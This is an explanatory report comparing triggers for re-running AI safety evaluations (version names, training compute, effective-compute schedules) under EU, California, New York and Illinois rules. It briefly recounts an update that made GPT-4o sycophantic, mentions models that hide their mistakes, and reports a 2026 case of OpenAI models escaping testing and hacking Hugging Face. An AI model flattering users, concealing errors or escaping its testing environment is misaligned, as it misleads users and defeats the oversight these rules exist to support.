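# What should trigger a new safety evaluation of an AI model: version labels, training compute or measured capability

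## How AI models change and what a safety trigger does

A safety evaluation of an AI model is a set of tests of what the model can do and how it tends to behave. Developers use it to judge whether people could use the model to cause serious harm (such as by building a biological weapon or attacking a power grid) or could lose control of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, reports that twelve companies published or updated policies on managing such risks in 2025. A few governments have also begun to turn parts of the practice into law. The duties usually apply to a "new" model or a "frontier" model, meaning one near the limit of what current AI can do.

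Developers keep changing a model after it goes on sale. After enough changes, the old test results no longer describe the model customers use, and somebody has to decide when that point has come. A trigger is the event or measurement that makes a safety duty apply. The four main candidates for triggering a new evaluation are every named release, a set amount of computing power, a measured rise in ability, and a regular schedule that covers everything a developer runs. How well each one works depends on how developers build and change models.

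### From base model to product

Training starts with pre-training, a large run that builds a model's general abilities. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound and adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. The result is called a "base model". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Starting a run of that size is a deliberate decision, which makes pre-training an obvious point at which to apply a rule.

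Post-training is all the training a model receives after pre-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on chosen examples, such as a large collection of medical scans. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones, based on people's preferences or an automatic check of whether mathematics or code is correct. Post-training needs less computing power than pre-training, and a developer can repeat it many times on one base model, including after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of the gains since January 2025 to post-training and to extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from bigger models and bigger pre-training runs. Abilities can also accumulate over successive rounds, so several modest updates may add up to a large change even if none of them looks like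 a new model.

Post-training changes a model's behavior as well as its abilities. In spring 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, and the model became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update, as its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) recounts, and the model kept the name GPT-4o throughout. (A system card is a developer's public report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards.)

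A developer can also use distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Distillation can give a small model much of a large one's ability with very little training, but because it needs a teacher, it cannot produce a model more capable than the best existing one.

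Other changes do not alter the model's weights. Many current models work through a problem in written steps, called a "chain of thought", before answering, and they tend to do better on hard problems when the developer allows more computing time per answer. OpenAI offered GPT-5's reasoning model with a setting, gpt-5-thinking-pro, that applies more computing to each question in parallel. It did not rerun its safety evaluations for this more powerful configuration because it considered the results for the ordinary setting "strong proxies", a judgment that may well have been right.

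The software around a model, which engineers call scaffolding, can also change. It includes the tools, memory and instructions that let a model browse the web, run code or work through a long task. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), a dated list of changes to its services for programmers, includes many such additions. On September 29, 2026, the company gave agents built on its service a browser to operate. On November 24, it paired four existing models with software for clinical questions and a dedicated index of medical sources. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that safety policies schedule re-assessment around training, so nobody examines scaffolding rewritten between assessments. They designed an experiment to measure how much this matters by holding the model fixed and varying only its scaffolding, but they did not run it.

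### Names, snapshots and moving pointers

A version label is the name or number that a developer alone chooses for a model. Most labels look like software version numbers. A point release changes only the part after the point, as from 5.1 to 5.2. No technical standard requires the change to the model to be small, though a reader might assume it is. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, after GPT-4.5, and released GPT-5.5 a year later. The technology news site The Next Web described GPT-5.5 as the first model since GPT-4.5 for which OpenAI had redone the base training in full. If so, OpenAI used a whole new number for GPT-5 without a new pre-training run, then gave the model that did have one a point number.

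Version naming is no more consistent among open models, whose weights anyone can download. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) examined model names on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and found that very few included a version. Of those that did, 67% used only whole numbers such as v1 and v2. The study suggests that the site may have no established guidelines or enforced standard for versioning.

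Brand names are too imprecise for programmers, so developers also issue identifiers, the exact strings that a customer's software sends to call a model. Some identifiers refer to a snapshot, a frozen copy of the model, and often include its date. Others are aliases, which the developer can move from one snapshot to the next. The two can look alike. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) records that OpenAI put dates in its identifiers up to GPT-5.5 and then switched to code names.

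Even a frozen snapshot of a model can behave differently over time. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier, but it does update the systems around the model, including safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for harmful content. It warns that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behavior. Classifiers are among the safeguards that an evaluation is supposed to check, and they can differ between March and June even if a customer calls the same frozen model.

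"Preview" and "experimental" describe the terms of service, and are silent on danger and on testing. Google sorts its Gemini models into four classes:

- A "stable" model usually does not change.
- A "preview" model may already serve in customers' finished products, but Google can retire it on as little as two weeks' notice.
- A "latest" identifier is an alias that Google moves with every new release, after a two-week warning by email.
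- An "experimental" model is a trial version, typically unsuitable for finished products. In Google's *experimental models*, a page from early 2025, the company reserved the right to swap one for another without notice.

A developer can release a model as a preview and withdraw it without ever releasing a stable version. By mid-2026, Google listed Gemini 3 Pro Preview as shut down and listed no stable Gemini 3 Pro. A safety duty that began only with a stable release would apparently never have applied to that model.

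Changes to a model are hardest to follow when its name stays the same. OpenAI's identifier chat-latest calls whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI introduced it on May 5, 2026, and moved it to a new snapshot on May 28, June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24. The company also fixes models without renaming them. On September 25 it fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images. It said the fix improved results on visual tasks, including operating a computer, and advised affected customers to rerun their own evaluations. Some changes are surely harmless. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster with the same weights.

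OpenAI at least logs these events. *Silent Updates* (2026) reviewed nine providers and found that all of them offer versioned identifiers, but only five document a snapshot that customers can keep using, and only two publish a central list of which snapshot each alias currently points to. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has used the identifier deepseek-chat for several generations of model since May 2024. Outside researchers complain about this the most, because they need to know what they tested. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), on pitfalls in security research, warns that one model name can cover different internal versions and that even a small change to a model's standing instructions can affect its behavior. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that researchers also cannot assume a new version will behave much like the last.

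### Three kinds of rule

Arguments about triggers often run together rules that do different jobs.

A scope rule decides which models or developers have any duties. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, limits its safety chapter to models "with systemic risk", roughly those advanced enough to cause society-wide damage. The maker of a small translation program has no duties under that chapter, however often it updates the program.

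A re-evaluation trigger is a condition that requires a developer to assess a covered model again. One developer has promised to do so "prior to any major updates that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such policies, gave this one zero for evaluation frequency because it contains no specifics. The graders wanted both a fixed period and a set change in effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms and data so that equal amounts mean roughly equal ability. As written, whether the promise requires a new evaluation depends on how "major" and "meaningfully" are interpreted.

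A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must have stronger safeguards in place. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology is the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In August 2025, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5's reasoning model could do this, but it treated the model as High and switched on the safeguards.

Suppose a developer updates a covered model every month, and the ninth update pushes it past such a threshold. The scope rule already covered the model, so it requires nothing new. The threshold requires stronger safeguards only after someone measures the model and finds that it has crossed. The re-evaluation trigger determines whether anyone measures it that month. A policy with a strict threshold and a vague trigger may therefore protect people less than it appears to.

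### What a full assessment takes

A full assessment is the complete set of dangerous-capability tests, risk analysis and sign-off that a policy or law requires. Samwald and colleagues describe four steps. The developer identifies the serious risks the model could pose, analyzes each one, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the steps.

Analysis takes most of the labor. Evaluators give the model question sets and practical tasks, attack its safeguards, and may run trials that compare what people can achieve with and without its help. They must also draw out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Under the EU Code, elicitation must match the skill of likely misusers, with extra training, better tools and more computing time where those help. Evaluators should have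 access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the developer must generally bring in independent evaluators as well as its own. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods.

Between September 3 and November 17, 2026, OpenAI released seven general-purpose models, from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Sol. Seven consecutive periods of 20 business days would take 140 business days, and there were only about 53 between those dates. Teams can work in parallel and start well before a release, so this does not prove that giving each model its own 20 days is impossible. But GPT-6.1 Sol followed GPT-6 Sol by just a week, and the count excludes the image repair, the added tools and every move of chat-latest. Nobody runs a full assessment on each change, and the EU Code does not require it. Samwald and colleagues let developers reuse the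 parts of an earlier assessment that still hold, and call for lighter, often automated tests between full assessments. A screening test is a light test that helps decide whether a full assessment is needed.

### Five tests for a trigger

Developers will fully assess only some changes, so the trigger has to select the right ones. Five questions help compare candidate triggers, and a trigger that does well on one question often does badly on another.

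1. Can outsiders see that the trigger was met? Anyone can read the date of a public release. The amount of computing that went into a training run is usually known only inside the company, unless the company reports it.

2. Does it fire before harm is possible? OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o only after people had begun using it. Developers also use models internally before selling them, and a trigger tied to the sale comes too late for whatever goes wrong in that period.

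3. Does it miss dangerous changes? A rule that counts training will not register a new set of tools. A rule that measures only ability could have passed the GPT-4o update, where the fault lay in how the model treated people.

4. How easily can a developer avoid it? Choosing a humbler name costs nothing. Splitting one large update into several small ones takes more effort, and may happen without any intent to evade, simply because frequent small updates are how a company prefers to work.

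5. What does it cost? The bill includes evaluators' time, computing power and delayed products, and false alarms use up the same scarce specialists who would otherwise be testing a riskier model. Delay can cost safety too. If every change had to wait 20 business days for its tests, so would the repair of a model that was already misbehaving in public.

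## The case for evaluating at every named release

Of the four candidate triggers, a release is the easiest for an outsider to see. When a developer puts a model on sale under a new name, customers, journalists and competitors learn of it the same day and can look for the safety report that should come with it. In autumn 2026, anyone could have gone online, listed OpenAI's new general-purpose models and checked whether each had a system card, but nobody outside the company could have listed its large training runs.

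A release also leaves little room for argument about when the duty to evaluate begins. If a law required a new evaluation only when a model had become notably more capable, the developer would have to test the model to find out whether the duty applied. The developer and a regulator might then disagree about whether the tests were good enough or the gain large enough, perhaps with the model already on sale. The developer sets the release date itself, usually some way ahead, so it can book evaluators in time. Employees who want longer for testing can point to a fixed event, and the company has a commercial reason to finish testing before then.

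A duty to evaluate every named release applies whatever the developer changed. A new model that is no better at biology or hacking than the last one, but flatters its users or hides its mistakes, would still need an evaluation. So would a small model distilled from a larger one, however little computing power its training took. However, OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o kept the old name, so a rule triggered only by new names would have missed a prominent example of the problem it is meant to catch.

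Lawmakers also have reason to favor releases as the trigger because a release sets the day when outsiders can start checking, and lawmakers do not have to choose the tests. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of state laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe California's approach in similar terms: companies design their own risk management and publish the evidence behind it, and government bodies get powers to verify the companies' claims.

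US lawmakers have not tied these duties to version numbers. California, New York and Illinois each require a report when a developer deploys a frontier model that is either new or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. A New York bill on training data, described in MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*, would likewise apply when a developer releases or substantially modifies a model. In *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, the AI company Anthropic proposed a national standard with much the same trigger. A developer would publish a system card at deployment and update it if the model is "substantially revised". None of these texts treats a change from version 5 to 6 differently from a change from 5 to 5.1. The trigger is a release plus a judgment about how much the model has changed, and making that judgment is most of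 the difficulty.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The threshold is meant to exempt smaller companies behind the frontier.

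The Act's threshold of 10^26 operations applies to the total from the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. If a developer trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the result is a frontier model. Every direct descendant of that model is also a frontier model, however little extra training it receives, because the total can only grow. The threshold that determines which models the Act covers therefore doesn't help in deciding which updates to a covered model matter.

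The reporting duty starts when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. A developer that lets customers build products on a model has therefore deployed it, even if the developer calls it a preview and never releases a stable version.

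Before or at the moment of deployment, the developer must publish a transparency report on its website. What goes into the report depends on the developer's size:

- Every frontier developer must give its web address, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.
- A large frontier developer, one whose revenue together with its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, the part that outside evaluators played, and the other steps it took under its own safety policy.

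"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A smaller developer's report does not have to discuss catastrophic risk. A system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information.

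Under SB 53, a release in California triggers publication of a report, but whether it also triggers a new evaluation depends on what the developer has promised. The law prescribes no tests itself. It requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a safety policy, called a "frontier AI framework", that describes how the company assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how it reviews those assessments when deciding to deploy. A developer that promises in its framework to fully assess every substantially modified model is legally bound to do so. If the framework allows the developer to reuse results from an earlier model, the new report may largely summarize old tests.

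The Act defines twelve terms, but not "substantially modified", "new" or "version". A large developer's framework must describe how the company "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The company could choose a certain gain on a set of benchmarks, a certain amount of extra training, or any change to the weights. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Smaller developers do not have to publish a framework, so they may have no written definition.

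Californian lawmakers had considered a sharper threshold, based on spending, in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that the bill would have applied to anyone who trained a model with at least $100 million of computing power, or who spent at least $10 million of computing power fine-tuning such a model. Spending records would have been enough to apply that test, but it would have exempted any cheap modification, however much it changed the model.

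*More on SB 53*, an essay critical of the drafting, points out that SB 53's rule on modified models clearly covers changes by the original developer but leaves unclear whether it covers changes by an unaffiliated party. Suppose a company publishes its weights and a stranger fine-tunes them. The original developer has not deployed the modified version. The stranger is a "frontier developer" only if that person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the law's threshold. A small fine-tuning job on someone else's model probably does not qualify, so on that reading nobody has to file a report.

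A large developer that fails to publish a compliant report or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The Act sets no civil penalty for a smaller developer that skips its report.

SB 53 also requires a yearly review of its definitions, but the review does not cover the trigger. By January 1, 2027, and each year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department's web page for the review, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, lists the criteria, which include whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The department accepted public comments until June 1, 2026. In August, the State of California's entry for the review in a register of agency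 reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no report filed yet. The department can only recommend changes, and only the Legislature can make them. An earlier draft of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

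### New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law

New York ended up with almost the same wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Lawmakers agreed to replace the text, and Hochul signed the replacement, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, on March 27, 2026.

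The replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's 10^26 and $500 million thresholds, the contents of its transparency report and the wording of its trigger. Like California's law, it does not define "substantially modified", despite the governor's concern about specificity. Large developers must again explain in their frameworks how they decide what counts.

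Three differences between New York's Act and California's SB 53 could matter for the trigger. New York requires a large developer to describe its approach "in detail", a phrase SB 53 does not use, so a framework that only promises to use good judgment would be harder to defend. New York's maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules to implement it. That office could presumably define "substantially modified", or at least tell developers what a detailed explanation must contain, without new legislation. California gave no agency a comparable general power over the trigger.

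Illinois followed in July 2026 with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which repeats the trigger, again without defining it. But from 2028, a large developer there must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in any state. The auditor can see unredacted documents and could compare a company's definition of a substantial change with the updates it released. As of summer 2026, it was unclear whether the federal government would contest the three laws under a December 2025 executive order on state AI rules, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*.

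### The same weights under three names

Suppose a large developer already sells a model called "5", which took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and has a transparency report. The developer trains it further and gets noticeably better weights. It can sell these same new weights as "6", sell them as "5.1", or put them behind the existing "5" identifier without announcing the change.

| The developer ships the weights as | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | What the text leaves open |
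|---|---|---|---|
| "6" | A report by launch day, including summaries of risk assessments, if the model is "new" or substantially modified | The same | Whether a new name is enough to make a model "new" |
| "5.1" | The same report, if the change is substantial under the developer's own published test | The same, but the developer must describe its test in detail, and state rules could add to it | How big a change must be, and which earlier version to measure it from |
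| A silent update to "5" | The same as for "5.1" | The same as for "5.1" | The same, and how anyone outside would find out |

Every row describes weights that were trained with more than 10^26 operations and that third parties can use. Replacing the weights behind an old identifier appears to meet the definition of deployment, because customers can then use a model they could not use before. The rows differ in how easily the company can deny that the model is new.

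If the company called the model "6", it would be awkward to deny that the model was new. The launch announcement would presumably describe it as new, and calling it a light revision of "5" would invite ridicule, whatever the legal merits. If the company called it "5.1", whether it needed a report would depend on the framework. If the framework measures changes by ability, the answer should be the same as for "6", because the weights are the same. But a company could still argue that "6" needed a report because it was new, while "5.1" did not because it was not substantially modified, and no definition in either law plainly rules that out.

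A large developer can lawfully update a model silently only if the change is not substantial. A substantial change requires a transparency report, which must be conspicuous and give the release date, so making such a change silently violates SB 53. The Attorney General would still have to learn of the violation, perhaps from an employee or from a customer whose software began behaving differently. The law protects employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks if they report violations to the authorities.

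A literal rule requiring evaluation at every named release would cover "5.1" and "6" without anyone having to decide what "substantially" means, but it would miss the silent update. The statutes can cover the silent update, but only by giving up the simplicity that made a release attractive as a trigger.

The answer would matter much less if the developer's revenue were below $500 million. The developer would owe the shorter report for "6", and for "5.1" or the silent update if either changed the model substantially. That report might differ from the old one only in its release date.

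Suppose the improvement arrives in ten monthly steps, each raising the model's score on some dangerous-capability test by two points, from 50 to 70, and the company's framework treats a gain of ten points as substantial. Every step falls well short of that if the company compares it with the previous month's version, but the fifth and tenth steps qualify if the comparison is with the last version that had a report. Neither state's law specifies which comparison to use. A framework could solve this by naming the last reported version as the baseline, but a company that didn't do so would not obviously be breaking the law. The literal rule avoids the problem as long as each step has a name. It would require ten evaluations, most of which would probably find very little.

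### Objections and replies

One objection is that developers choose the names, so a company that finds evaluation expensive could call a major upgrade "5.1" or release it without a new name. The state laws partly address this because they do not depend on the name. Companies also want credit for their improvements. A better model that nobody knows about wins few new customers, and a small change in the version number may persuade buyers to wait for the next release. A large improvement is therefore likely to come with an announcement, even if the developer would prefer to avoid an evaluation.

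Neither reply fully answers the objection, because the company that chooses the name also writes the definition, and it cannot break its own rule if the rule is too vague. xAI (2025), the maker of the Grok models, declared that its framework complied with SB 53. In the June 2026 edition, xAI commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year, and adds that it "may also conduct" smaller evaluations "at appropriate trigger points" to decide, among other things, whether a report needs updating. The framework gives examples of these points, but the word "may" lets the company choose whether to run the evaluations. The yearly assessment is a much firmer commitment, but it does not depend on releases.

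A release trigger could also make the naming problem worse. If every named release requires weeks of evaluation work and unnamed ones require none, developers have a reason to name fewer of their changes, and customers and researchers would lose information they now get. One remedy is to count any change to the weights behind a public identifier as a release. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to evaluate every change to the model behind its chat-latest identifier, and full assessments that often are hardly realistic. It would be more realistic to require a short public notice and a screening test for each change, with a full assessment only for changes that the screening flags. The release would then determine only the timing of an evaluation, because its depth would depend on a measurement.

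SB 53 and the RAISE Act allow a developer to publish its report "concurrently with" deployment, so outsiders may first read about the risks on the day customers get the model. A large developer's framework must cover how it reviews assessments before deciding to deploy, but neither law requires anyone outside the company to approve the result. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that Californian lawmakers are considering a proposal to station independent auditors at the companies building the most advanced models. Auditors on site could presumably see a model before its launch and notice an update that the company never announced.

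Finally, a release trigger does not address harm that a model causes while it is still inside the company. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made this request in August 2026, after its models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had previously opposed the law. SB 53 already covers internal use, through the framework and through regular summaries of risk assessments to the state's emergency office, but those duties do not depend on the release trigger. A more aggressive bill, SB 27, introduced on December 7, 2026, would delay the use of new models for AI research inside the companies, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That delay could apply months before a model had a public name.

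## The case for counting computing power

A developer can give new weights any name, but producing them requires running many chips for a long time. Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. The EU and three US states use training compute to decide which models their rules cover. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind once used a related measure, effective compute, to decide when to test their models again. OpenAI and Anthropic have dropped that approach, and Google DeepMind appears to have done the same.

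### Estimating training compute

A language model processes text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. During training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training software then works out how to change each parameter so that the prediction improves. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, chiefly its weights.) Making the prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the changes takes about four. That gives a rule of thumb:

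training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25, FLOP. Doubling either the number of parameters or the number of tokens doubles the total.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include this formula and a second method based on hardware, in which the developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they reached. One of the Commission's examples uses H100 chips, which can perform 989 trillion operations per second, and assumes that training reaches half of that. At that rate, 10,000 chips would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days.

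Both methods are rough. The formula suits "dense" models, in which every parameter helps process every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so multiplying by the full number would overstate the total. The Commission accepts any method the developer believes is accurate within 30%. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU's most important threshold.

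Deciding which computing to count is harder than adding it up. The Commission generally counts all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes the computing used to generate private training data, even examples that the developer later throws away. The Commission excludes safety tests, failed experiments whose only use was what researchers learned from them, and the training of helper models that score the model's answers.

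### Why count operations at all

The main attraction of counting computing power is that it can give regulators early notice. A release rule takes effect only when the model goes on sale, and nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. But a developer has to reserve chips for a large training run well in advance, so it knows before the run starts roughly how much computing power it will use. A regulator could therefore hear about a powerful model months before its launch, in time to arrange outside testers or ask about security.

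Compute is also a single number that a company can estimate cheaply. The Commission considered it infeasible to list every ability that makes a model "general-purpose", and chose training compute partly because it combines model size and amount of data in one figure that is "reasonably straightforward" to estimate. A small company can find out in an afternoon that its model is far below a threshold, without hiring anyone to test it for biological or hacking abilities.

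Training compute also does not depend on the model's name. The developer in the earlier example could sell the same weights as "6", as "5.1" or as a silent update to "5", and it would report the same total each time. Splitting the training into ten small updates would not lower the total either, as long as the rule adds them together.

The drawback of counting computing power is that many developers no longer publish their figures. The Commission can demand them, but journalists and outside researchers have to estimate them.

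### The thresholds in law

Three numbers matter most, and each is a scope rule:

| Training compute | Where it applies | What passing it means |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU | The model is probably "general-purpose", if it can generate language, or images or video from text |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", so its developer must assess and reduce that risk |
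| 10^26 operations | California, New York and Illinois | The model is a "frontier model", which brings the reporting duties of SB 53 and its counterparts |

The lowest threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. The Commission gives the example of a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but doesn't qualify because it can only transcribe speech. A model below the threshold could still qualify if it were unusually versatile.

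The threshold of 10^25 has more force because it comes from the AI Act itself. A model above it is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The provider (the company that develops the model and puts it on the market) must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" of the model meeting the threshold or of it becoming known that it will, whichever comes first. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total compute before the main pre-training run, and to send the notification then if the estimate is above 10^25.

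A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep counting compute for as long as it develops the model. Suppose pre-training takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the provider notifies nobody. A year later it decides to add 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, which will bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25. The duty to notify begins as soon as the provider knows that the extra training will push the total over the threshold, probably before that training starts.

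The provider can contest the presumption by arguing, with its notification, that its model exceptionally does not pose systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The natural argument is that the model is well behind the most advanced ones, supported by benchmark results, or by forecasts if training is not finished. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Promising good safeguards will not work, because in the Commission's view a model still poses the risk that its safeguards are there to reduce.

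The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument and end only if the Commission accepts it. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially. For example, a provider that won its case with weak benchmark scores would presumably have to do so if later post-training raised them a great deal. This is one of the few places where EU law ties a new review of a particular model to a change in its abilities.

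The Commission may also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The Commission therefore relies on compute in ordinary cases and is supposed to use evidence about what a model can do to correct mistakes. How well this works depends on whether the Commission notices a highly capable model that nobody had to report.

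The Commission can adjust the threshold and add other indicators as technology changes, and it has promised to review the guidelines when necessary. In May 2026, the official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still listed only the July 2025 text. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

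### When an outsider modifies a model

Many companies build on models that others trained. The AI Act does not specify when such a company becomes responsible for the result, so the Commission decided that the company becomes the provider of the modified model if modifying it takes more than one third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly, in ways the original developer could not reasonably foresee.

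The Commission applies different rules to the original developer. It treats everything the developer does to a model after the large pre-training run as work on the same model, so later training never creates a new model, however much compute it uses.

| Original model | Who trains it further | Added compute | Result under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^25 | An outside firm | 1.5 × 10^25 (38%) | The firm becomes a provider with systemic-risk duties, and must notify the Commission |
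| 4 × 10^25 | An outside firm | 1.2 × 10^25 (30%) | The firm normally does not become a provider |
| 4 × 10^25 | The original developer | 3 × 10^25 (75%) | No new model; the developer's existing duties continue |
| 8 × 10^24 | The original developer | 3 × 10^24 (38%) | No new model, but the total passes 10^25, so the developer must notify the Commission |

In the first and third rows, an outsider that adds 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP takes on a new set of duties, while the original developer can add twice as much without creating a new model. They are treated differently because the rule is about who is responsible. The original developer already has to assess the model's risks throughout its life, so the Commission can hold it to account without treating the modified model as new. The one-third rule therefore cannot be used to decide when a developer should repeat its tests.

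When the original developer keeps its compute figures secret, the rule can treat the same additional training of the same model differently. An outside firm that cannot know or estimate the original compute must use a substitute limit, which for a model with systemic risk is one third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Suppose the firm adds 5 × 10^24 to the model in the first row. If it knows that the original took 4 × 10^25, it is below the limit of 1.33 × 10^25, but if it cannot know or estimate that figure, it exceeds the substitute limit and becomes a provider.

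The guidelines also don't explain whether an outsider must add up the compute used in successive modifications. Two rounds of 10^25 operations would each fall short of one third of the original model's training compute, but together they would equal half of it. For now the question is mostly theoretical, because few outside firms use close to that much compute. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as "primarily forward-looking".

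### Schedules based on effective compute

Legal thresholds use raw compute, which doesn't reflect improvements in training methods. Effective compute includes them. If a new model performs as well as the old method would have with four times the compute, its effective compute has risen fourfold, even if the developer used no more chips than before.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on September 19, 2023, turned this into a testing schedule. The company promised to evaluate its models for dangerous capabilities after every 4x increase in effective compute, including during training. It also promised an evaluation every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

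Anthropic combined the 4x interval with a safety buffer. It aimed to design its tests so that a model would trigger them while its effective compute was still 6x below the level the company considered dangerous. A model that just missed triggering the tests could grow by 4x before the next evaluation and should still be 1.5x short of that level (6 ÷ 4 = 1.5). The remaining gap was meant to let training continue safely while staff ran the tests. The scheme works only if the growth of dangerous abilities with effective compute is predictable.

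OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a shorter interval in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The company promised to evaluate "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", including whenever effective compute more than doubled and after every "major algorithmic breakthrough". OpenAI set no maximum time between evaluations, although its safety team had to send a report to the company's leaders every month.

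Google DeepMind chose the longest interval. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced its policy on May 17, 2024, in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. Under the *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, the company was "aiming to evaluate" its models for every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, a weaker commitment than Anthropic's "will conduct". The company roughly estimated that a 6x increase in effective compute meant a model 2 to 2.5 times larger. That fits the formula for training compute, since a developer that enlarges a model and its training text by the same factor must make each about 2.4 times larger to reach 6x.

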